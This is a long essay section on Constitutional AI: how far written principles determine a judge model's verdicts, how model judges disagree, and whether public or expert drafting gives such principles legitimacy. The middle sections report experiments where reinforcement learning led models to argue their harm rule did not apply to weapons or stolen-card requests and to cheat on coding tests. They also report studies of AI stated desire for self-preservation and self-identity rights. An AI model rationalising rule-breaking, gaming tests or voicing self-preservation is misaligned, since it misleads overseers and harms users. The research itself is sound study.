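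## How much a written principle settles

Even an honest judge has to work out how a principle applies to each case. One of the sixteen principles that Bai and colleagues wrote for comparing answers required the feedback model to choose the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. That settles the shoplifting question, because nearly everyone who fits the description would steer the user away from theft, but it doesn't settle questions on which such people would disagree.

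### Two hard cases

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a parent plans to homeschool because evolution and climate change conflict with the family's beliefs. The parent, who has only a high school diploma, wants a science curriculum that avoids both topics but still prepares the children for college. Suppose a feedback model must choose between two answers. Answer A is a detailed curriculum without the two topics. Answer B explains that colleges will expect students to know about both and offers a curriculum that includes them.

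The four adjectives in the principle favor different responses here. Suppose a judge scores A's advantage over B as +3 for friendliness, +1 for politeness, −1 for wisdom and −2 for ethics. With equal weights the total is +1, so A wins. If wisdom and ethics count double, the total is −2 and B wins. The principle includes no weights, so the judge has to supply them.

The judge also has to decide whose harm counts, since the children will live with the result but did not ask the question. It has to decide whether leaving out a well-established theory is misleading when the parent knows it is missing. And it has to guess whether a parent who gets no help will do something else, perhaps buy a worse curriculum, which is a question of fact that no ethical principle could answer.

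In the second case, a user wants a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in Gen-Z slang and emojis to make it more relatable to friends on social media. Answer A rewrites it, while Answer B declines and suggests sharing the account in her own words. The judge has to decide whether slang demeans the testimony or brings it to people who would not otherwise have read it, and how far the choice belongs to the family. Wise and ethical people could choose either answer.

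The phrase "more likely say" is also ambiguous. It could mean predicting how most such people would reply, or judging which reply is wiser. If 60 percent of thoughtful people would decline, the first reading favours B, while the second could favour either answer. The other principles in the set do not resolve this. One favours the more "friendly, amiable, conscientious, and socially acceptable" reply, and another the more age-appropriate and family-friendly one. Because the program draws one principle for each comparison, the verdict could depend on which principle it draws.

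The principles leave some cases unsettled because "harmful" and "wise" have no fixed meaning, so a model has to rely on what it learned about them in pretraining. Their brevity isn't the cause, since the rule for permutations was even shorter and settled every case. Researchers can see how much the model contributes by changing either the text or the judge while keeping the other fixed.

### Changing the text

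Using more principles did not raise the harmlessness scores of the 2022 revisions. This is unsurprising, because Bai and colleagues describe many of the sixteen principles as quite similar and concerned with harm in general. A model with one notion of harm would make much the same revisions whichever of them it was given. Principles that differ in content provide a better test of how much the written principle affects the revisions.

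Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran such a test at Anthropic in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They wanted to discourage five traits in what a model says about itself, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. They wrote four principles aimed at each trait for one preference model and used only general principles about the good of humanity for another. Both used the same questions, answer pairs and 175-billion-parameter feedback model, so any difference came from the principles.

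The researchers tested both preference models on nine sets of questions about these and related traits. One question was whether the AI would say it should shape the political and economic world to serve its own goals. The general principles worked nearly as well as the specific ones for some traits and slightly worse on average. They did worst on insistence on a self-identity, where the preference model favoured the harmless answer only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less closely connected to what is good for humanity.

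The general approach is described as a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", but the feedback model drew from several versions of it. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) lists nine, lightly reworded. One is to put the good of humanity before the AI's own interests, which comes close to naming some of the traits in the test. The feedback model also saw worked examples in its prompt, so it had more guidance than the description suggests.

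The result also depended on the preference model's ability. On these traits, the general principles worked only with the largest preference model, and performance jumped between 52 billion and 175 billion parameters. Recognising that an AI's wish to keep its options open might threaten humanity takes several steps of reasoning that the principles do not state. Smaller preference models still learned to recognise ordinary harmful replies rather well.

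Kundu and colleagues then trained policies by reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers judged the policy that was trained on the general principles and human comparisons for helpfulness to be almost as harmless as one trained on the 2022 principles. A policy trained on the general principles without the helpfulness comparisons became evasive after about 250 steps.

The two constitutions led to opposite answers on whether the AI has a right to self-identity. The answer from the policy trained on the 2022 principles was that AI systems have some basic rights to define a sense of self, while the answer from the policy trained on the good-of-humanity principle was that it has no such rights. Someone who cares about the good of humanity could hold either view, so the general principle alone does not determine the answer. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge this as a significant drawback, because a very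 short constitution "offloads important normative questions to an opaque AI model". They also found that detailed principles gave finer control over particular harms.

### Changing the judge

If the wording of a principle were enough to settle how it applies, competent judges would agree on what it requires. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, using 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. They had five open models judge whether replies in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations, and for two of those rules this happened in more than 85 percent. One of the two requires a response to clearly recognise a right to universal equality and fair treatment, and the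 other requires it to indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

A reply that gives a pancake recipe does nothing against equality, but it does not clearly recognise a right to equality either. Much of the disagreement probably comes from cases like this, because Constitutional AI has no step for checking whether a rule applies. The experiment may also exaggerate the problem, because Anthropic wrote the rules for choosing the better of two responses, and a judge can often say which response fits a rule better even when neither fits it well.

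One dissenter in five is also a low threshold for disagreement. If each judge made independent mistakes on 13 percent of the conversations, the five would disagree on about half of them, even if the rule were perfectly clear. They would have to be wrong nearly a third of the time to disagree on 85 percent, so ambiguity is a more plausible explanation for those two rules.

Zhang and colleagues used more capable judges and a much more detailed text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the full 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The three models then graded 5,000 responses from OpenAI models. Each pair of judges agreed on between 68 and 77 percent of the responses, with an average of 72 percent. Given how often each judge found fault, they would have agreed on about 52 percent by chance. Zhang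 and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, which means the judges' agreement covered about 42 percent of the distance between chance and perfect agreement.

The contractors who ranked responses for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. The model judges in the study by Zhang and colleagues were not noticeably more consistent, even with a long written specification. However, the two studies used different tasks, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately generated difficult requests.

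The disagreements were mostly about meaning rather than oversights, and in both of the following cases each model could point to a real provision. For the homeschooling request, o3 accepted a curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, because it contained no scientific falsehoods. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected it, reading the guidance on factual accuracy to cover deliberate omissions. For the Holocaust testimony, Gemini accepted a refusal, reasoning that an assistant may politely push back when a request goes against the user's interests. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the refusal, citing an exception for transforming user-supplied text.

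A longer text thus gives judges more provisions that can conflict. Zhang and colleagues treated a request as a sign of such conflict if all five OpenAI models broke the specification when responding to it, according to most graders. This happened on 0.7 percent of the requests where the models' responses differed least and 9.7 percent of those where they differed most. If five quite different responses all fail, the specification may allow no acceptable response. For example, an assistant that helps with a risky but possibly legitimate research request may breach the safety guidance, while one that refuses may breach the instruction to assume good intentions.

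The specification also had gaps. When a user in a dangerous situation wanted to build tools for self-defence, every OpenAI model declined to explain how to make a firearm from household items. Some also suggested other ways to stay safe, while others only refused. The graders passed all the responses, although some were much more useful than others. A feedback model choosing between two of them would need a standard of its own.

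### Borrowing from the courts

Courts have long applied general language to cases its drafters did not foresee. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that AI models are in a similar position to judges, with training data serving as precedent. But judges normally publish reasons, follow earlier rulings and answer to higher courts. Caputo and colleagues point out that AI training has no comparable safeguards, and no record of the drafters' debates to consult when a rule is unclear. They tried two legal devices.

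The first was to tell the judges how to interpret a rule. The researchers adapted twelve strategies from legal practice, such as sticking closely to the wording or reading a rule broadly in light of its purpose. They then had all five models use the same strategy on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. Disagreement was usually at or near its highest when the models were given no strategy. But the best strategy varied, and for some rules only a few of the twelve reduced disagreement.

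The models also differed in how broadly they interpreted rules by default. All five tended towards broad interpretations, some more strongly than others, but most interpreted a rule against toxicity, racism and other harms narrowly. A developer who picks a feedback model therefore also picks a way of interpreting the constitution, even if no one has examined it.

The second device was to reword the rules. Here, a single model judged each conversation twelve times, once under each strategy, and the researchers measured disagreement by entropy:

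disagreement = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of readings that reach a given verdict. With two possible verdicts, this is 0 when all twelve readings agree and 1 when they split evenly. A single dissenter gives 0.41. For the rule that a response must minimise overall threats to humanity, the average was 0.41, as high as if one reading in twelve had dissented in every conversation. A second model then proposed new wordings and kept those that reduced disagreement. Requiring a response to prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm brought the figure down to 0.03.

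But judges can agree on a rule that its author did not intend. One original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version says responses must not "promote or condone" them, and disagreement fell from 0.27 to 0.03. The pancake recipe now plainly complies, as does a neutral description of torture, which arguably failed the original rule. Most of the seven people who checked the new wording saw no substantial change in meaning, even though it replaced a duty to oppose cruelty with a duty not to endorse it. The researchers accept that their method improves consistency without guaranteeing that a rule does what its author meant.

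### From preferences back to principles

One can also ask how much of people's judgment a list of principles could capture in the first place. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, started from human choices between responses and searched for the principles that best reproduce them. Formally, they looked for the constitution c that maximises

agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c

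Here p_o stands for the original choices and p_M(c) for the choices model M makes when it applies c. Because the definition depends on the model, the best constitution for one model may not be the best for another.

In their procedure, a model suggests principles that could explain each choice, such as preferring the more polite response. The program merges near-duplicates, checks how often each remaining principle matches people's choices, and keeps those that match most often.

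They tried this on 648 pairs of responses, each judged by four people, and used the majority's choice as the correct answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o did about as well with a generated constitution as when it was simply asked to pick the better response. It already shared most of these preferences, so listing them added little.

Findeis and colleagues then tested how far a constitution could move the model by reversing every label, so that the response people liked less counted as correct. Without a constitution, GPT-4o matched 34 percent of the reversed labels. With a constitution built from the reversed labels, it matched 61 percent on pairs not used to build it. The constitution changed many verdicts in the intended direction, which suggests that it can do more than name a topic, but GPT-4o still got 39 percent of the labels wrong. In a smaller version of the test, GPT-3.5-Turbo received the same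 constitutions and did no better than chance.

Some of the loss comes from the labels, because people disagree and the researchers broke ties at random. Some also comes from lost nuance. On the original labels, GPT-4o did very slightly worse with a constitution than without. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the model may have focused on the listed principles where it would otherwise have made a subtler judgment. They also warn that quite different lists of principles can fit the same choices equally well, so a good fit does not show why people chose as they did.

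The procedure also picks up habits that nobody would write into a constitution. Some of the generated lists of principles favoured verbose or redundant responses. Choosing the response with a numbered list matched people's preference 73 percent of the time, though only 12 percent of the pairs offered that choice. Developers who write principles in advance leave such habits out, which is an advantage over learning from raters. But they also leave out good judgment that people can exercise without being able to put it into words, such as how much legal detail a worried tenant can use.

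### Rules and reasons

Unlike the 2022 principles, Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 consists mostly of explanation, with firm rules for only a few extreme cases, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Askell and colleagues avoid narrow rules partly because of how a model might generalize from them. A model that learns always to recommend professional help when a user raises an emotional topic, even when this does not serve the user, might conclude that it is the kind of AI that cares more about protecting itself than about the user.

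They also include an instruction that, where the document is unclear, Claude should adopt the reading that makes it most coherent, given its text, its explanations and what Claude understands of Anthropic's intentions. This resembles Ronald Dworkin's view that judges should read the law in light of the principles that best justify it. Caputo connects Dworkin's legal philosophy with Constitutional AI. Results from He and colleagues suggest that such an instruction could make readings more consistent, though they did not test this one.

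OpenAI moved in a similar direction in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI retired much of its detailed guidance on style because it expects more capable models to need judgment where instructions give no answer. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, within firm limits set by the company, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest evidence of that intent. For the Holocaust testimony, a judge can therefore start from what the user wants, a starting point the 2022 principle lacks, but must still decide how strong an objection would justify refusing.

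Explanations can settle cases that a bare rule leaves open. If an accuracy rule is explained as a way to keep users from being deceived, a judge can see that the homeschooling parent, who chose the omissions, is not deceived. But the children might be, and the judge must still decide whether the rule is meant to protect them too. Explanations also give a model more material for arguing that a rule does not apply. But Li and colleagues found that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret those rules as an excuse for breaking them. They did not test whether this held after further training that rewarded breaking the rules.

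### When later training rewards breaking the rules

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) added that pressure in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They wrote three constitutions for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters. Each had the same five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses. The model had not favoured America or those cheeses before, so these two rules made it easy to check whether it had learned the constitution.

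The constitutions differed in the reason they gave for following the rules. The "bare" one gave none. In the "assigned" one, the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them to the model. In the "value-grounded" one, the other four rules followed from the one about America. The model was to avoid harm, for example, because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

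The researchers trained models on documents about the rules and on answers written with the constitution in view, and finally used reinforcement learning with a Claude model as the judge. The models learned the new preferences. When they had to explain their choices, the assigned-rules model's explanations cited its constitution, and the value-grounded model's cited benefits to America.

The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The original gpt-oss-20b, which had no character training, went from answering 8 percent of these requests harmfully to 82 percent in 60 steps. The character-trained models had reached 60 percent by then and had caught up by step 120. When the researchers also kept rewarding adherence to the constitution on some of the other prompts, the figure at step 120 was 65 percent. The three constitutions gave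 overlapping results. A model trained without the rule against harm learned the behaviour about as slowly, so that rule did not cause the delay.

The models had not forgotten their rules. By the end, in 92 percent of the character-trained models' harmful answers, the reasoning beforehand argued that the rules did not cover the request, compared with 34 percent for gpt-oss-20b after the same training. One model reasoned that a shiv was "just a small weapon". Their reasoning about a request for help with using stolen credit card details took a similar form under all three constitutions:

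| Constitution | Reason given for avoiding harm | Argument for answering anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rules | None | The request is about crime, but not violence |
| Assigned rules | The constitution assigns the rule | Nobody suffers physical harm |
| Value-grounded rules | America's lead in AI depends on trust | The user only wants an analysis |

The reward favoured one conclusion, and the models produced an interpretation that led to it, though an honest judge might raise the same points about where harm begins and ends. Putting the constitution back into their instructions did not bring the rate of harmful answers close to its earlier level.

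In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained models on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating. On one set of tasks that no honest solution can pass, gpt-oss-20b's cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 percent. The assigned-rules and value-grounded models also learned to cheat, with no clear difference between them, and the researchers did not test the bare-rules model. The character training still had some effect, as these two models cheated about half as often as gpt-oss-20b on short written tasks unlike the programming ones.

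The experiments covered one fairly small model, with a single round of character training for each constitution, and the researchers deliberately rewarded the bad behaviour. The value they chose, America's standing in AI, also limits what the comparison can show about reasons. It gives a model a motive to obey a rule against harm, but does not help it decide whether a shiv or a stolen credit card falls under the rule. Much of the explanation in Anthropic's constitution gives the purpose of its guidance, which is more directly relevant to where that guidance applies. No one has tested whether explanations of that kind would hold up better under the same pressure.

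### What a published text makes visible

Bai and colleagues hoped that a short written list would make training goals more transparent than human labels do. They argued that developers cannot avoid choosing some principles, even if these stay hidden or implicit. With a written list, a critic can object to a particular line, and the developer can change it and produce new labels without hiring new raters. The developer can also give the same judge the same two answers under two different principles and see whether its verdict changes. This is much harder with people, who may remember their first verdict.

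But the list only partly determines the labels. The judge also relied on its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which encode how it interprets "harmful", how much politeness matters, and the other things it had to supply in the two hard cases. Publishing the principles does not reveal what the weights encode, and the judge's comparisons are no easier to summarise than human ones.

The same text can also have different effects depending on when a model learns from it. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a model write short reflections that applied a constitution to about 51 million documents. They then trained 3-billion-parameter models, one with the reflections throughout pretraining and another with them only near the end. Both models learned from the same text in total and then went through the same further training. The first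 followed the constitution better. In moral dilemmas that neither had seen in training, it gave truthfulness and justice the highest priority, while the second favoured learning and creativity. The first also chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often. These are small models, and late exposure was enough to make a model resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers. Still, nobody could have predicted the difference in priorities by reading the constitution.

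Examples can reveal some of what a description leaves out. Liu and colleagues predicted the side effects of training much better by comparing examples of responses that support and oppose each value than by using the values' descriptions, even without looking inside the model. A developer could therefore publish its judge's verdicts on a few hundred hard cases alongside the constitution, and report how often those verdicts change with a different judge or a slight rewording. Outsiders could then see how the judge applies the constitution, at least in cases like the published ones.

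The developer would have to repeat the exercise whenever it trained the model further. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiments, training changed how the models interpreted the rule against harm, even though the constitution's wording stayed the same.

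## Whose judgment the principles carry

Even if outsiders could see exactly how a judge applies a constitution, they could still ask why that text should guide a model so many people use. Thoughtful people disagree about the homeschooling curriculum, and training has to favour someone's answer. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three reasons a developer might have for training on other people's judgments. The paper is mainly about RLHF raters but also applies the distinction to Constitutional AI.

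### Extension, evidence and authority

Under extension, raters stand in for the designers, who lack the time to judge every response. Raters should answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any judgment they dislike. Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

In the evidence model, raters tell designers something the designers don't know. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or a community's opinion, such as whether it finds a word offensive. Designers who disagree with the raters still have a reason to change their minds. Coyne's example is Anthropic's earlier RLHF work, which let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

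If raters have authority, they have the right to settle a question, and designers should act on their decision even if they think it is mistaken. Coyne doubts that a single rater could have this right. A group might have it, as a kind of "mini-legislature", if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the designers have agreed to defer to them.

Take the request to rewrite a great-grandmother's Holocaust testimony in Gen-Z slang and emojis. Suppose 60 percent of the judges favour the rewrite and 40 percent would decline:

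| Role | Question for the judges | Suitable judges | Meaning of the 60–40 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which reply would the designers choose? | People who think like the designers | Some judges misread the designers |
| Evidence about a fact | Would the rewrite do harm? | People who know the subject, such as Holocaust educators | The majority is probably right |
| Evidence about opinion | What does the community think of the rewrite? | A representative sample | The community is divided |
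| Authority | What should the assistant do? | A random, representative group | The rewrite wins, if the majority rules |

These readings call for different training labels. If each of 101 judges independently has a 60 percent chance of being right about a fact, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time, and a label near 1 is reasonable. If the 60 percent instead measures how opinion is divided, the label should stay at 0.6. A feedback model's soft label of 0.6 could mean either uncertainty or a prediction that people would disagree. A majority vote over 101 runs of the model would not improve accuracy on a factual question as much as 101 independent judges would, because the runs tend to make the same mistakes.

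Coyne argues that the right role depends on the question. Designers may decide an assistant's tone, since it is their product and nobody else has much claim to decide. Factual accuracy and offensiveness both call for evidence, which for offensiveness is what the community thinks. Questions that reasonable people persistently disagree about, such as whether an assistant should take sides in a political controversy, call for authority. The testimony raises several of these questions at once. Coyne therefore recommends collecting separate judgments on each aspect of a response, but acknowledges that someone must then decide how much each aspect counts.

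### Whether the mixture is coherent

Coyne regards Constitutional AI as a mixture in which designers extend their own views by choosing the principles, and the model applies those principles using what it learned from human writing. That writing is evidence of what words such as "harmful" mean and how people use them, and the evidence may reflect independent moral thinking, community standards or both. Coyne notes that such a mixture is often incoherent in ordinary RLHF, because a rater who tries to match both the designers' views and some independent standard may match neither.

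Coyne allows one exception, when the designers themselves want to follow an outside standard, because raters who follow that standard are then also doing what the designers want. The 2022 principle about a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" seems to fit this exception, since it directs the judge to a kind of person and not to Anthropic's researchers. In Constitutional AI, people also write the principle and a model applies it, so no single rater has to fill both roles. The mixture is therefore coherent in theory.

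Revising the principles to change a model's verdicts is coherent only if the designers can say why they reject those verdicts. When Bai and colleagues rewrote principles because the policies had become preachy, they might have been correcting a tone they disliked, or they might have concluded that a wise person wouldn't preach. The difference hardly matters for tone, but it matters more for whether an AI has a right to self-identity, a question on which the two constitutions tested by Kundu and colleagues led to opposite answers. There is no established fact or settled public opinion on that question for a model to have learned, so its verdict is poor evidence of anything beyond its own training.

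Coyne suggests that the model's contribution might sometimes count as authority instead of evidence. This is hard to accept under Coyne's own conditions, because the people who wrote the pretraining text are not a representative sample of any population, and designers filter and reweight that text as they like. Any authority a constitution has must come from the people who chose its principles.

Responsibility may also seem to move from the developer to the process when it hasn't. Coyne warns of developers who advertise a process as evidence or authority while keeping most of the control, so that they appear less accountable for the results. A company would be doing this if it blamed a bad reply on "the constitution" when it had written the text, chosen the judge and supplied the worked examples itself.

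### A constitution from a public vote

Bai and colleagues thought that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop and refine their sixteen principles. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 drew on more sources, including the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and other organisations' principles for AI, but the company still chose what to include.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, tried getting the principles from the public instead. The researchers, from Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 American adults representative by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

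Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and those that training on a constitution could not implement, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity.

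To choose among these, they sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and gave each statement a score:

consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. A statement with 98 percent support in group A and 70 percent in group B has nearly 89 percent support overall but scores 0.69. One with 86 percent support in each group scores 0.74. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so the first statement would fail and the second would pass, even though the first is more popular overall. This scoring protects a minority from being outvoted, as long as the minority appears as one of the groups.

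The researchers based the cut-off on the size of Anthropic's constitution, not on public opinion. They counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number, partly to reduce the risk that training would fail. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They acknowledge that such decisions could affect how well the final list represents the public's views.

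About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human comparisons for helpfulness. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. Ratings of harmlessness differed by 22 Elo points, a preference of about 53 to 47 percent, which was only just statistically significant. The paper labels that result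 inconsistently, so it is unclear which model did better.

Some differences in the models' replies matched differences in their constitutions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the scientific consensus that it was real, while the other model declined to answer. But the public model declined more often to give an opinion on political questions. Its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, plausibly because the representative sample that wrote its constitution had asked for impartiality.

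The experiment shows that a public process can change a model's behaviour, but it did not measure how closely the model followed any principle. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on designing constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated this for models trained with Constitutional AI.

The high level of agreement also does not show that participants wanted the same behaviour. They voted on general statements without seeing examples of what a model would do, and Huang and colleagues accept that people can agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. Supporters and opponents of the Holocaust rewrite could all vote for "AI should be respectful". The process also did not weight the principles, and it left the model to resolve conflicts between them.

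Coyne thinks Collective Constitutional AI probably combines authority with evidence, which is generally the most plausible mixture. The participants choose the principles, and the model extends their judgment instead of the designers'. The sample largely meets Coyne's condition that participants be representative, at least of Americans. The condition that designers agree to defer is harder to meet in a research experiment, because a company can study the public's principles without committing to use them in its products.

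### Consultation at OpenAI and Anthropic

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked people about particular responses instead of general principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same responses by applying OpenAI's Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

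The 80 percent figure is less reassuring about the Model Spec than it looks, because some of the agreement may come from the model that did the ranking. OpenAI acknowledges that this model had earlier been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the text. A different ranking model might have given a different figure.

Researchers and a reasoning model both drafted changes to the Model Spec that would reduce the disagreements. The researchers could catch points the model missed, such as the importance participants would place on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but their method would not scale to many more participants. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. Reviewers weighed risks participants had not considered, such as mass political persuasion.

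In Coyne's terms, this is evidence about public opinion. The participants informed a decision that OpenAI made, and the company did not ask them afterward whether the final proposals matched what they meant. It lists legitimacy among the study's limitations because people may find a process with many automated parts hard to interpret.

The consultation behind Claude's 2026 constitution was narrower. Askell was the main author, and Anthropic says it sought feedback from outside experts and from Claude. Willison counted fifteen external reviewers in the acknowledgements, two of them Catholic. Anthropic expects to keep consulting experts in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology. Carlsmith described the decision-making process as "pretty informal" and much like any private company's, with an organisation chart and people who have the final say. Askell said that many hard questions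 come up to her, and that she takes some to more senior colleagues.

On the *Scaling Laws* podcast, Rozenshtein suggested to Askell that the document is distinctively Western, with much about autonomy and little about social harmony. Askell replied that it aims for the character of a "well-liked traveler", someone whom people in many cultures regard as good even when they disagree with some of that person's values. Businesses that deploy Claude could also tell it to give more weight to social harmony. Like the wise and friendly person of 2022, the traveler is an ideal, and Anthropic and Claude still have to imagine what such a person would do.

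Anthropic got feedback on the constitution from Claude and, according to Carlsmith, even asked what it would want the text to include. Claude's comments could help show whether a model will understand a passage as intended. They are weaker evidence that the values are right, because Anthropic had already trained earlier models towards similar values, and that training may be why a model approves of a passage. Carlsmith also suggests an experiment in which Claude rewrites the constitution, trains a successor on it, and lets the successor do the same. Nobody knows whether the results would become strange or "quite enlightened".

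In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks Anthropic to make a modest commitment to consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus about every change, and to announce publicly if it overrides either. The author and the model could then advise on changes but not block them, and the public would hear about any override but have no say in the decision.

### The objection from legitimacy

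Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, argues that no amount of expert consultation would be enough to give AI systems legitimacy, by which Abiri means a widespread belief that those with power exercise it rightfully. AI systems increasingly influence what people read and how governments treat them, and Abiri identifies two obstacles to accepting this power as legitimate. The first is opacity, because people cannot follow how a system reaches its decisions. The second is the lack of a political community, because a system built on statistical patterns takes no part in the debates through which citizens come to accept authority.

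Publishing a constitution reduces some of the opacity because people can examine the general principles, but it does little to explain a particular decision. If a private company writes the constitution, publishing it does not address the lack of a political community. The company is still making political choices for everyone else and asking them to trust it. Abiri proposes that the public write a constitution through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations, and that every frontier model operating in a jurisdiction be trained on it.

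Abiri presents this as a thought experiment that assumes Constitutional AI works as its developers say. Much depends on that assumption, because if judges disagree about what a text requires, or later training changes how a model reads it, citizens could win a vote on the wording without controlling the model's behaviour. Carlsmith makes the related point that "ethical" in Claude's constitution means, in practice, whatever Claude takes it to mean while generating training data. Abiri's plan does include AI courts, which could in principle review such readings.

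Developers can reasonably reply, as Bai and colleagues argued, that they cannot avoid choosing some principles, so it is better to publish them. OpenAI similarly describes its Model Spec as a public reference point that people can criticise and help improve. Carlsmith adds that publication can restrain the company. If Anthropic replaced its long document with an instruction to do whatever its chief executive says, people would notice and could protest. He acknowledges that a company could conceal such a change, and that protest might achieve nothing.

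This reply answers the complaint about secrecy better than the complaint about power. Readers of a published constitution can object to a line, but the company decides whether to change it. Carlsmith largely accepts this, and says that when people ask for democratic input, he thinks first of elected governments, not focus groups or panels of experts. He adds that even American democracy would not be enough, because Claude affects people worldwide.

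Public drafting also has drawbacks. If every model in a country were trained on one constitution, they might all share its mistakes. Carlsmith wants companies to try different approaches partly so that their models don't all fail in the same way. Coyne points out that keeping decisions with developers also keeps responsibility with them. Abiri defines legitimacy by what people believe, so a well-publicised consultation could increase it without giving the public any real power, which is the kind of misdirection Coyne warns about.

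The objection is therefore strongest for contested political and moral questions, and weak for matters like tone or arithmetic. Constitutions cover all of these in one document, so the same people are unlikely to be the right ones to write every part.

### Correcting a case and revising a text

Amplification also raises the question of whose judgment counts. Christiano and colleagues left open who H should be, and if H works for the company training the model, H' extends that company's views just as a written principle does. But H sees the case being judged. When copies of X report on two transit designs, H can notice that one would make a particular group of riders wait much longer and weigh that against the cost before answering, which someone who wrote "choose the design that serves the city better" a year earlier could not do.

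People who write constitutions can respond to cases too, but only afterwards, by changing the wording and generating new labels. Askell describes the 2026 constitution as a living document. She said that if Anthropic came to think a passage was wrong, it would have to change the text and publish the new version, and could not quietly train Claude against the existing one.

Revising a principle is a powerful form of human feedback, because a single edit can change thousands of verdicts, but it is imprecise. Suppose researchers read 500 of the 182,831 comparisons from 2022 and find 25 bad verdicts. They reword a principle, which corrects 20 of these but makes 10 good verdicts bad. The error rate in the sample falls from 5 to 3 percent. At that rate, however, about 3,700 labels across the full set that had been right are now wrong, and researchers who recheck only the original 25 will miss them.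 In amplification, H's decision applies first to the case in front of H, and if H' generalises badly from it, H's later answers can correct that.

Revising the principles would come closer to this if people recorded decisions about individual cases alongside the text. Askell has suggested a body of "case law" in which each case describes a difficult situation, how Claude reasoned about it and how it should have reasoned. A feedback model trained on many such decisions would resemble H', and developers could check its judgments against those of the people who made the decisions.

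Revising the principles also reopens the question of whose authority they carry. If a representative group writes the principles and the company's researchers edit them after seeing the results, the researchers' views replace the group's. Coyne calls a mixture of authority and extension "flatly inconsistent" for this reason. To preserve the group's authority, the company would have to take the troublesome cases back to the group and accept its answer.

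Whoever revises the principles also has to recognise when a result is bad. That was easy with the preachy replies, which anyone could read in a few seconds. A flaw in a transit design might take ten years to show, and rereading the principle would not reveal it sooner. H would have copies of X to help look for the flaw before choosing. A person revising a constitution could have the same kind of help, but the 2022 method did not provide it.
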